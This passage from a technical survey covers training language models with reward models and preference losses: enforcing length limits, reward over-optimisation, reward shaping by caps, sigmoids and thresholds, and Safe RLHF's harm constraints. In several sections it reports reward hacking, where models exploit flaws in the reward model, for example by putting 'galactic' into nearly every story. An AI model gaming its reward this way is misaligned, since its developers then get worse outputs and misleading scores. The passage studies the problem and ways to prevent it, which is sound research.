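*Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second term to the loss that discourages gaps between two answers' scores above a cap, Δ*. The two terms balance when the gap is Δ*/2. The cap is lower for similar answers, with similarity measured by either the ratio of their lengths or their meaning. This slightly improved the reward model's accuracy, but it is a poor fit for a strict word limit. Summaries of 100 and 101 words have a length ratio of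 0.99, so the method would keep their scores close together, while a developer enforcing a 100-word limit wants them far apart.

### Pass-or-fail labels

A developer can instead label each output separately as a pass or a fail. If the reward model estimates the probability of a pass as σ(s), a score s above zero means that a pass is estimated to be more likely than a fail. With enough examples, the model gives the 99-word summary a positive score and the other two negative scores. The reward model in *Instructions are all you need* has this kind of absolute scale, since it returns the probability that an output meets a requirement.

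Absolute labels set the zero point of the reward, but locating the limit still requires examples near it. If every passing response in the data has at most 60 words and every failing response has at least 160, the limit could be anywhere in between.

Developers sometimes turn absolute labels into comparisons by subtracting one score from another. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the summaries of 99 and 101 words differ by 1, and those of 101 and 103 words differ by 0. Training on these differences keeps the tie, which shows that the score drops abruptly at the limit rather than falling steadily with length. Ordinary preference data would either leave out the tied pair or make labelers pick a winner.

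Lee and colleagues compare training on absolute rewards with training on differences between rewards. Taking differences cancels any error that affects all answers to a prompt equally, such as when a grader is too generous on one topic. But it can make the estimates of linear models noisier, so neither method is always better. The researchers analyze prediction error in general and do not test whether either method learns a sharp limit.

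### Logistic, squared and hinge losses

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preferences. The three best-known losses for this date from 2023 and 2024. They all use a preference margin h, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer, relative to the reference model it started from:

h = log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

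Here π is the model's probability of writing an answer, and π_ref is the reference model's. At the start of training, h is 0. When h is 5, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces the score difference in the Bradley-Terry loss with βh, where β is a constant. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO, unrelated to the barrier method of the same name) uses a squared loss. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, shown here in the form from *Cal-DPO* (2024). The table gives the push on h for β = 0.1. The losses have different scales, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

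| Method | Loss | h = 0 | h = 5 | h = 12 | When it stops pushing the pair apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Never, though the push fades |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | 10 | 0 | −14 | At h = 1/(2β), here 5 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βh) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | At h = 1/β, here 10 |

IPO narrows the gap between the two answers in a pair once that gap exceeds its target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that using the same target for every pair strengthens the signal when the two answers are close in quality and weakens it when they are far apart. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the original version of SLiC, which compares the model's own log-probabilities without a reference model and adds a supervised term. That term still affects training after the hinge reaches zero.

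*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) treats all three losses as members of one family, each defined by a convex function of the margin. The choice of function affects how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, so each loss needs its own value of β.

All these loss curves depend on the preference margin, not on the size of the violation. If a 100-word summary is the chosen answer, the loss at a given margin h is the same whether the rejected summary has 101 words or 160. SLiC's hinge is therefore unrelated to a hinge penalty on excess length. Switching from DPO to SLiC changes how far training separates the two answers in each pair, but not what counts as a violation, which the pairs determine.

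A developer can restore information about the size of a violation by changing the training target. Whitfill and Slocum use the loss (βh − w)², where w is the amount a labeller would pay for the better answer. A program could instead calculate w as the difference between the two answers' penalties. With the threshold from the first table of penalties, w would be 1 for a 100-word answer against a 101-word one, 1 for 100 words against 160, and 0 for 101 against 160. With the hinge of 0.02 points a word, the three values would be 0.02, 1.2 and 1.18.

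### When the starting model prefers the wrong answer

DPO measures progress from the reference model, so its loss can fall while the model still prefers the rejected answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, published in May 2026, analyses this failure. Suppose the reference model is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely to write a 101-word summary that breaks the limit as a 99-word one that meets it. If training reduces this ratio to e³, or about 20, then h, the log of the reduction, has risen from 0 to 5. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47, and IPO would stop there, although the model still strongly favours the longer summary.

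Training on a reward with a KL term can give the same result. Let δ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The best policy has

δ = δ_ref + (reward difference) / β.

With δ_ref = −8, a reward difference of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the best δ for reward training is −3, because the reward gained by overturning the starting preference would be smaller than the added KL penalty. DPO's loss, however, keeps falling as δ rises, so the paper concludes that the two methods have the same objective only if the best reward-trained policy prefers the chosen answer in every pair.

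This conclusion depends on the same answer in each pair always being labeled the winner. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.5 means that the chosen answer wins only 62% of comparisons. If the data contained both outcomes in that proportion, DPO's loss would be lowest at h = 5, which gives δ = −3, the same as reward-based training. The two methods give different results when each pair has only one recorded winner, as is usual.

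With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1, the paper finds that its condition fails for 45.5% of pairs. The rewards would shift δ by only 0.20 on average, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.7 across pairs. Much of that variation may come from length. A text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer usually has a lower one, even if the model gives each token a high probability. For an upper limit on length, where the chosen answer is the shorter one, the starting preference may often be right already.

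The paper proposes two remedies. The softened version, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds γ times the average δ to the objective of reward-based training. This turns the DPO loss into

−log σ(βh − γ[1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected)]).

The subtracted term raises the margin required for a low loss, especially when the reference model assigns both answers a low probability. The inverse probabilities of whole texts would be so large that the pressure to widen the margin would be almost constant, whatever the value of γ. But the published results vary with γ, so the experiments probably use rescaled probabilities.

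The hard version requires δ to be at least γ for every pair in the data. Its loss is −log σ(βh − βΦ), where the correction Φ is a softplus (a rounded hinge) of the shortfall γ − δ_ref. If γ is 1 and δ_ref is −8, Φ is about 9. This moves the midpoint of the logistic curve from δ = −8 to δ = 1, so training still pushes δ up strongly at δ = −3. Φ is close to zero for pairs whose δ_ref is already well above γ.

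The published experiments test only the softened version. The table compares it with DPO on two measures of general quality and on IFEval, the benchmark of simple, checkable instructions. For the last row, the researchers first degraded the reference model by training it on rejected answers from 20% of the data.

| Test | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 25.1% | 26.6% |
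| Arena-Hard | 28.9% | 32.6% |
| IFEval, strict | 34.0% | 35.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, spoiled reference | 17.2% | 27.6% |

The large gain with the spoiled reference fits the theory, but preventing negative targets is not the whole explanation. In a separate test, a simpler fix that raised every negative δ_ref to zero scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, while CPO scored 34.0% under the same judge. The improvement on IFEval is about six of its 541 prompts, which is weak evidence of better compliance.

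Even the hard version constrains only the pairs in the dataset. A model could rank every 99-word summary in those pairs above its 101-word alternative and still write a 110-word summary of a new article.

### Preference pairs built around a limit

The most direct way to teach a limit through comparisons is to write it into the prompt and rank the answer that breaks it lower. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, does this with existing preference data. It discards pairs whose lengths differ by fewer than 10 words, then makes two new examples from each remaining pair. In one, the limit is set at random between the two lengths, so the shorter answer is preferred. In the other, the limit is 10 words above the longer answer, so both comply and the original preference is kept.

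In 1,894 of the 2,977 remaining pairs, the longer answer had been the better one. For these pairs, the preferred answer depends on the limit, which teaches the model to adjust its length to the limit instead of always being brief.

The researchers trained with DPO and counted any answer over the limit as a violation. For Llama-2-70B, the violation rate was 65.8% after ordinary DPO and 7.1% when training also included the new pairs. A version of DPO that penalised length had a rate of 45.0% at its stronger setting. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already followed most limits, the rate fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. When the researchers cut the test limits to a tenth, the Llama-2 model trained on the new pairs exceeded fewer than 10% of them, while the ordinary DPO model exceeded almost all.

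Few of these comparisons include an answer that is just over the limit. If two answers have 80 and 130 words and the limit is chosen at random between them, the longer answer is at most 5 words over in only about 10% of cases. The shorter answer, which wins, is 25 words under the limit on average. The model may therefore have learned to stay well below the limit without learning exactly where it is. Three published examples fit this explanation, with answers of 12, 31 and 70 words for limits of 20, 40 and 80.

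*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) compared training on pass-or-fail preference pairs (DPO) with training on direct rewards (GRPO). Both methods used the same checking programs and the same prompts, which had up to five requirements each. For DPO, the researchers paired an answer that met every requirement with one that failed at least one. For GRPO, they turned the checks into a reward for the model's own outputs. Both methods started from the same two 8-billion-parameter models, one with supervised training only and one that had also been through DPO.

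| Starting model | Test | DPO on pairs | GRPO on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | IFEval | 76.9% | 85.8% |
| Supervised training only | IFBench | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| Supervised training and DPO | IFEval | 79.7% | 89.7% |
| Supervised training and DPO | IFBench | 29.3% | 30.6% |

GRPO did better in all four comparisons, but the form of the label may not be the only reason. The pairs came from five other models, so DPO never corrected the trained model's own mistakes. The pairs were also skewed toward easy prompts. Of the cases in which the models met every requirement, 54% had one requirement and 2% had five.

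*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also found that DPO scored slightly below GRPO on programming tasks when several checkers ranked the answers. But the paper's own ranking-based method scored highest on math problems with added instructions, so learning from rankings does not always mean weaker compliance.

Preference pairs can also isolate a single violation. Nishida and Ishiguro (2026), in *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, trained models to describe a photograph in one sentence of 10 to 14 or 20 to 24 words, with simple or complex grammar and basic or advanced vocabulary. They first trained each model on descriptions that passed every check. For DPO, they then paired one of the model's own outputs that met every requirement with another that failed exactly one. Half of the length failures were too short and half were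 too long.

The table shows the share of outputs that met every requirement, including the exact word range, on 100 new images with eight requests each.

| Model size | Prompting only | Training on passing examples | With DPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 24.5% | 48.1% | 48.8% |
| 8 billion | 24.3% | 49.1% | 52.5% |
| 32 billion | 19.1% | 50.8% | 52.5% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating outputs that passed, not from the comparisons. The comparison stage used only 142 to 192 length pairs per model, and its gain was statistically clear only for the 8-billion-parameter model.

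Nishida and Ishiguro then changed the length ranges to 15–20 and 30–40 words and allowed more than one sentence. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's length compliance from 66.3% to 73.4% but lowered the largest model's from 20.9% to 16.6%. Most of the largest model's failures were too long, and many would have complied if they had stopped at the end of an earlier sentence. A simple program that stopped generation at the first such point raised the share of the largest model's outputs that met the vocabulary, grammar and length requirements together from 10.5% to 37.3%, without further training.

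## Should a reward model's score be capped, bent or cut off?

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so training that keeps raising its score can eventually make the answers worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. One defence is to transform the score before the training algorithm uses it. The table shows how three transformations change different raw scores.

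| Raw score | Cap at 5 | Sigmoid centred on 4 | Threshold at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.99 | 1 |

Capping a reward model's score at 5 is the same as subtracting a hinge penalty of 1 point for every point above 5. The penalty exactly cancels the gain, so training doesn't push the score up or down once it is above 5. A steeper hinge would push it back towards 5.

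### When a higher score means a worse answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the gold score rose and then fell.

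If the optimiser picks the best-scoring of n answers, the gain in gold score follows

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. A KL penalty made training settle earlier but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

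Random error alone does not explain the fall in quality. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of score then still brings half a point of quality on average, so a cap would only discard information. For quality to fall, the errors must have some other pattern, such as a reward model giving higher scores for a feature people dislike.

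More preference data delays the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the achievable gain in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The limit grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, so doubling the data justifies adding only about 0.7 to K. They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, √log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak quality, although log M sometimes fitted almost as well.

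Current models still over-optimise the reward model's score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write stories. The reward model's score kept rising, but the score on a separate writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

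Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits models trained directly on preferences, as in DPO. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

### Holding each reward at its useful limit

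In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They looked for the score at which each reward stops helping, which they call its proxy point, and used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human ratings.

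Training on either reward alone first raised this average and then lowered it. The rewards were correlated, so the best combination of the two scores differed from the peaks found separately. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the results of several runs and used its highest point as a pair of targets.

Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each average reward to equal its target. The weight on each reward is a learned Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the average is below the target and falls when the average is above it. If the weight becomes negative, training lowers the score, which a fixed cap never does. But the targets apply to averages, so a single reply can still score far above the proxy point.

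Across five runs per method, this approach did slightly better than one that only required the rewards to be high enough, and both beat ordinary training. Two other methods did worse. One maximised the rewards subject to an upper limit on each, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute its worse result to unstable training. The other applied a fixed-weight quadratic penalty to the distance from each target. All four methods used the same proxy points, so how training enforced them mattered a great deal.

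Setting the targets 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the final result, while setting them 10% too high let the model over-optimise. A version that used less compute searched for the targets during a single run, but it still needed regular access to the measure of true quality. A developer with that access could simply stop training when quality starts to fall.

### Bending the score with a sigmoid

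Preference As Reward (PAR), first released in February 2025, needs no estimate of where the score stops helping. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that the reward model would prefer the new answer to the reference. With several references, PAR averages the probabilities, but one worked about as well as ten.

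Early in training, the model writes answers similar to the references, so r − r_ref is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Raising the score from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 points above adds only 0.004. Fu and colleagues consider the score fairly safe to optimise near the reference, where the steep slope speeds up learning. They expect exploitation at high scores, where the flatter slope weakens the incentive to raise the score further.

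The flat end also helps the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during PPO training. Very large rewards make these predictions hard to learn, and bad predictions lead to erratic updates.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with several transformations. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against the model before reinforcement learning. The last column uses each run's best checkpoint, as measured on the team's own test set.

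| Reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR prevented the collapse but did not produce a better model than stopping training at the right time. Its practical benefit is giving the developer more time to stop. PAR kept working when training continued for a second epoch, but rescaling did not.

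The clipping range moves with the average score, so the cap rises as the model exploits the reward. Clipping's failure is therefore not evidence against a fixed cap. In a separate test, lowering a fixed cap reduced reward hacking. The log-sigmoid also flattens at the top, but it has no lower bound and starts to flatten at a higher score than PAR does. Either difference could explain its decline.

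The sigmoid is still rising where the score becomes unreliable. The reward model's predicted preferences matched an outside judge's verdicts up to a probability of about 0.8, beyond which the judge's win rate dropped. That probability corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. PAR therefore slows the model's pursuit of higher scores past that point but doesn't stop it, and Fu and colleagues expect reward hacking to appear if training lasts long enough.

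They also prove that the sigmoid gives the least noisy policy gradient among rewards whose average for each answer equals the sigmoid. The proof shows that using a probability is less noisy than using a random win or loss with that probability, but it does not compare the sigmoid with a cap or any other curve.

GRPO can undo much of the sigmoid's flattening of high scores, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. For example, four answers that score 6, 6.5, 7 and 8 points above the reference all get sigmoid rewards between 0.997 and 1, but the best one still gets an advantage of +1.23, compared with +1.52 from the raw scores. With a hard cap at 5 points above the reference, all four would tie and get an advantage of zero.

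When Fu and colleagues tested GRPO, they saw no reward hacking even with the raw score, and PAR did only slightly better late in training. They suggest GRPO is more stable because it has no critic. But Baldo and colleagues saw reward hacking with a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group average without dividing by the spread, so removing the critic does not always prevent it.

### Why a threshold can be the best reward

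Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which reward a designer should choose if a KL term will hold the model near its starting point. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then makes its best response. The designer first chooses a reward between 0 and B for every answer. The model then maximises that reward minus β times the KL divergence, which gives each answer a new probability proportional to

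starting probability × e^(reward/β).

This reweighting is called tilting. The example below uses three possible answers to one prompt, with β = 1 and B = 2. The thresholded reward gives 2 points to the good and very good answers and 0 to the poor one.

| Answer | Score | Starting probability | Tilted by the score | Tilted by the thresholded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 50% | 16.5% | 11.9% |
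| Good | 1.5 | 40% | 59.1% | 70.5% |
| Very good | 2 | 10% | 24.4% | 17.6% |
| Average score | | 0.80 | 1.37 | 1.41 |

The threshold raises the average score by making the poor answer rarer, but it makes the very good answer less common than tilting by the raw score does. The good and very good answers get the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of four to one.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward in this game is always a threshold. Increasing one answer's reward makes that answer more likely and takes probability from all the others in proportion. This raises the average score if the answer is better than the current average and lowers it if the answer is worse. The best reward therefore gives the maximum, B, to every answer above the average and 0 to every answer below it.

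The cut-off must equal the average score after tilting. Here, that average is 1.41, which correctly places the good answer above the cut-off. Rewarding only the very good answer would give an average of 1.27, because that answer is too rare at the start. For real prompts, Wang and colleagues sample several answers from the starting model and search for the cut-off that meets this condition.

This result assumes that the designer limits the range of the reward. If the designer limits the KL divergence instead, tilting by the raw score is best. By definition, that policy maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, so no policy with the same divergence can have a higher average score. In the example, the threshold moves the model further from its starting point than the raw score does, with a KL divergence of 0.33 compared with 0.27. Multiplying the raw score by 1.15 gives the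 same divergence as the threshold and an average score of 1.43, slightly better than the threshold's 1.41.

The paper's motivating example has the same ambiguity. It replaces two answers' scores of 1 and 2 with rewards of 0 and 3, which raises the better answer's probability from 23% to 69%. Tripling the raw scores would have exactly the same effect, because with only two answers, reshaping the scores only changes the size of the gap between them.

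The theorem also treats the reward model's score as the user's true benefit, so it does not directly address over-optimisation. Almost all of the protection against that comes from the bound B, whatever shape the reward has below it. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance, taken from the poor answer's 50%, of writing a nonsensical answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10 points. Tilting by the raw score makes the nonsense 88% of output. A simple cap at 2 points limits it to 0.24%, and the threshold limits it to 0.18%.

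### Softening the threshold

A small error in the score can switch an answer near the cut-off between 0 and B. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the threshold with

B × σ(α(score − cut-off)).

At α = 0, every answer gets the same reward and the model doesn't change. A larger α brings the curve closer to the hard threshold.

Softening can remove the advantage over the raw score. With α = 3, the value in one of the paper's worked examples, the good answer in the table gets only 1.14 points because it is just above the cut-off. The average score falls to 1.29, below the 1.37 from the raw score. Wang and colleagues prove that some value of α does at least as well as the raw score, but the developer has to find that value.

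Their experiments use the reward to choose tokens while an already trained language model writes, without training the model further. One method, ARGS, scores the most likely next tokens directly, and the other, controlled decoding, trains a separate network to predict the final reward. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B on questions from Reddit, where the unguided model scored 2.95.

| Reward used for guidance | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
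|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped score | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred on the sample average | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid centred on the calculated cut-off | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The softened threshold scored highest with both methods. The capped score did worse than the raw score with controlled decoding, perhaps because it could no longer distinguish between the best answers. But the same reward model was used to guide generation and to score the results, so some of these gains could come from over-optimisation.

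Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the answers. Their method won or tied in an average of 66.8% of comparisons with the raw score across the test settings. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of ties, since two equally good methods that tie a third of the time would each win or tie in 66.7%. In three tests graded by a different reward model, the softened threshold still did best, beating the raw score by 0.06 to 0.31 points.

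A plain cap was enough to prevent the worst failures. Increasing the weight on the raw score in ARGS raised the average score, but GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the answers as good as or better than the unguided model's. With a cap of 2 points per token, no reward hacking appeared even at high weights. The hard threshold also worked well when B was small. With a large B, making the sigmoid steeper eventually lowered the score, because the guidance pulled the model too far from its normal writing.

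The theory is also limited for text written one token at a time. The paper's bound on the KL divergence is B/β multiplied by the maximum number of tokens. With B = 12, β = 1 and 128 tokens, the bound is 1,536, which permits almost any change in the text.

### What flattening loses

Flattening the top of the score removes the difference between good and very good answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference matters most. Tilting multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its score, so a heavily optimised model mostly writes answers that score near the top of the range. If the original model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, about 63% of the optimised model's answers come from the original model's top tenth. In the paper's calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% correctly did almost as well as a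 perfect one at moderate KL divergence.

A cap gives the same score to every answer above it, which helps only if the reward model would otherwise rank those answers worse than at random. In an extreme case, optimisation leaves only the highest-scoring answers, and the reward model is reliable except perhaps within the top fifth. If it ranks that fifth correctly, the final answer beats essentially all the starting model's answers. If it ranks the fifth in reverse, the final answer beats only 80% of them. With a cap that ties the whole fifth, the final answer beats 90% of them on average, which is better than with the reversed ranking but worse than with the correct one.

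Reward models often rank different answers first. When Wang and colleagues used three of them to rank ten answers to each prompt, one pair ranked the same answer first for 36% of prompts and another pair for only 20%, where chance would give 10%. Some of this difference reflects different preferences in the models' training data, but it suggests that a top rank from a single model is weak evidence of an answer's quality.

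Zhang and colleagues try to improve the ranking instead of flattening it. They have GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers, identify how they differ, and add those differences to a grading rubric. On medical questions, a model trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model. Refining the rubrics with four varied pairs of very good answers raised this to 34.4%, while using one pair of good answers raised it only to 22.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, so it may have favoured models trained on its rubrics.

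Flattening the score can also slow learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be extremely slow when the reward varies little across a model's outputs, even if it ranks them perfectly. In the three-answer example, the variance at the start is 0.66 with the raw score, 0.56 with a cap at 1.5 and 1.00 with the threshold. By this measure, the threshold is the most informative at first, but its variance falls to 0.04 once 99% of answers are above a fixed cut-off.

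A sigmoid or a threshold also flattens the bottom of the range. An answer 4 points below the reference earns 0.018 under PAR and one 8 points below earns 0.0003, so training barely favors the first. If the lower score reflects dangerous advice and the higher one only clumsy writing, losing that difference could matter more than losing any difference at the top. A cap avoids this problem because it leaves low scores unchanged.

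### Penalising the exploits themselves

Dynalize, a method by Baldo and colleagues, leaves the score as it is and subtracts separate penalties for specific exploits. Every five training steps, a language model examines 32 recent outputs for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and proposes at most one new penalty. A second model checks every output for each listed habit, and each habit it finds lowers the score by a fixed 0.5 points. These are threshold penalties on behaviours, so two good answers that avoid the habits keep their full difference in score. Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled outputs trigger it.

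The table compares it with training on the reward model alone, using separate benchmarks for counselling and creative writing.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With added penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Unlike PAR, Dynalize improved the best checkpoint as well as the last one. But the two papers used different models, tasks and algorithms, and Baldo and colleagues' main comparison did not include a capped or bent score.

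The penalties can only address habits that the first model detects and the second can recognise. In counselling, until a penalty for beginning replies with "Okay" took effect, the share of such replies grew just as it did without Dynalize. Retraining the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found did not prevent reward hacking, and adding the penalties still improved the results.

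## How is a safety limit best combined with a reward for helpfulness?

When someone asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer is more helpful to that person, but a refusal is safer. A reward model that gives a single score has to trade off helpfulness and safety within that score. Some developers therefore train two reward models, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harm. Training should then raise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit.

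*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. These labels set the zero point of the harm score, so a positive score means harmful and a negative one means safe.

The table shows four possible answers to one request, with made-up scores for helpfulness (H) and harm (C) and a harm limit of 0. A linear penalty with weight λ gives a total reward of H − λC. A hinge penalty with slope k gives H − k × max(0, C). A gate gives H if C is at most 0 and −C otherwise, regardless of helpfulness.

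| Answer | H | C | Price 0.5 | Price 1 | Hinge 0.5 | Hinge 3 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 2 | −1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Borderline | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Dangerous | 4 | 6 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −14.0 | −6.0 |

The careful answer is the most helpful one within the limit. It scores highest with a linear penalty of weight 0.5, a hinge penalty of weight 3, or the gate. If the linear penalty has weight 1, the refusal scores highest, because a linear penalty also rewards an answer for being further below the limit. If the hinge penalty has weight 0.5, the borderline answer scores highest, because the penalty for exceeding the limit is too small to outweigh its extra helpfulness.

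### A price that rises and falls

Safe RLHF adjusts the price during training. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, and after each step the algorithm updates it by

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average harm − limit),

where α sets the speed. The price rises while average harm is over the limit and falls while it is under. In the first round of training, Dai and colleagues started λ at 1 and set α to 0.01 and the limit to 0. If average harm stayed at 5, the price would double after about 11 updates. If average harm then dropped to −5, the next update would lower the price from 2 to 1.81.

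The algorithm also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier on harm, so that a high λ doesn't make the updates larger overall. Helpfulness and harm have equal weight when λ is 1, and harm has 90% of the weight when λ is 9.

Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights on the harm score, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable weight. All seven alternatives were weighted sums that penalized the whole harm score, so the experiment didn't test a hinge penalty, which applies only to harm above the limit.

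After three rounds, human labellers judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, down from 53.08% for the original model. This drop can't be credited to the multiplier alone, because each round used newly labelled answers, and from the second round researchers also added prompts that had successfully attacked the previous model.

### Severe outputs hidden in an average

Dai and colleagues state their goal as a limit on every answer, but they replace it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer. Very safe answers can then offset harmful ones, just as a short summary offset a long one in the earlier example. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

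Averaging can conceal a few severe answers among many harmless ones in the same way. Suppose 90 answers score −2 for harm and 10 score +6. The average is −1.2, which meets the limit, so the weight on the harm penalty falls and training concentrates on helpfulness. A stricter limit helps only partly. Dai and colleagues lowered theirs to −3 in later rounds, but the model in this example could meet that limit by moving its harmless answers from −2 to −4 and leaving the ten severe ones unchanged.

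Peng and colleagues instead apply a hinge penalty to each answer's harm score. An answer with a score of −10 counts as 0, so it can't offset a harmful one. The penalty's slope grows during training in proportion to the average excess, up to a cap, and never falls. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with this method and with Safe RLHF, using the same helpfulness and harm models for both. GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

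| Training | Change in helpfulness | Average harm | Safe, by the harm model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Limit on the average | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Hinge on each answer | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

When the limit applied to average harm, the average ended well below 0, but 23% of answers were still harmful. In another test, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not improve safety, while training with the hinge reduced the number of unsafe answers.

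The hinge may do better partly because it is a stronger penalty. Its slope can only rise, while Safe RLHF's penalty weight falls as soon as the average harm score looks safe. The lower average harm in the table also suggests this, since a hinge gives no direct reward for lowering a safe answer's harm score from −7 to −12.

A limit can also apply to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes using CVaR in RLHF to improve a model's lowest-reward answers. In the example of 100 answers, the most harmful 20% have an average harm of +2, which breaks a limit of 0 that the overall average satisfies.

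Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, tested several limits of this kind on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They kept Safe RLHF's helpfulness and harm models and changed only how training used them. Their method sorts the harm scores of the trained model and of the starting model, then compares them rank by rank, starting with the worst. The weighted sum of the improvements has to reach a set amount, and the weights determine which ranks matter most.

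The table gives averages over three training runs. The share of safe answers is based on the harm model's judgments. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests not used in training.

| What the limit covers | Safe answers | Less harmful / more harmful than Safe RLHF |
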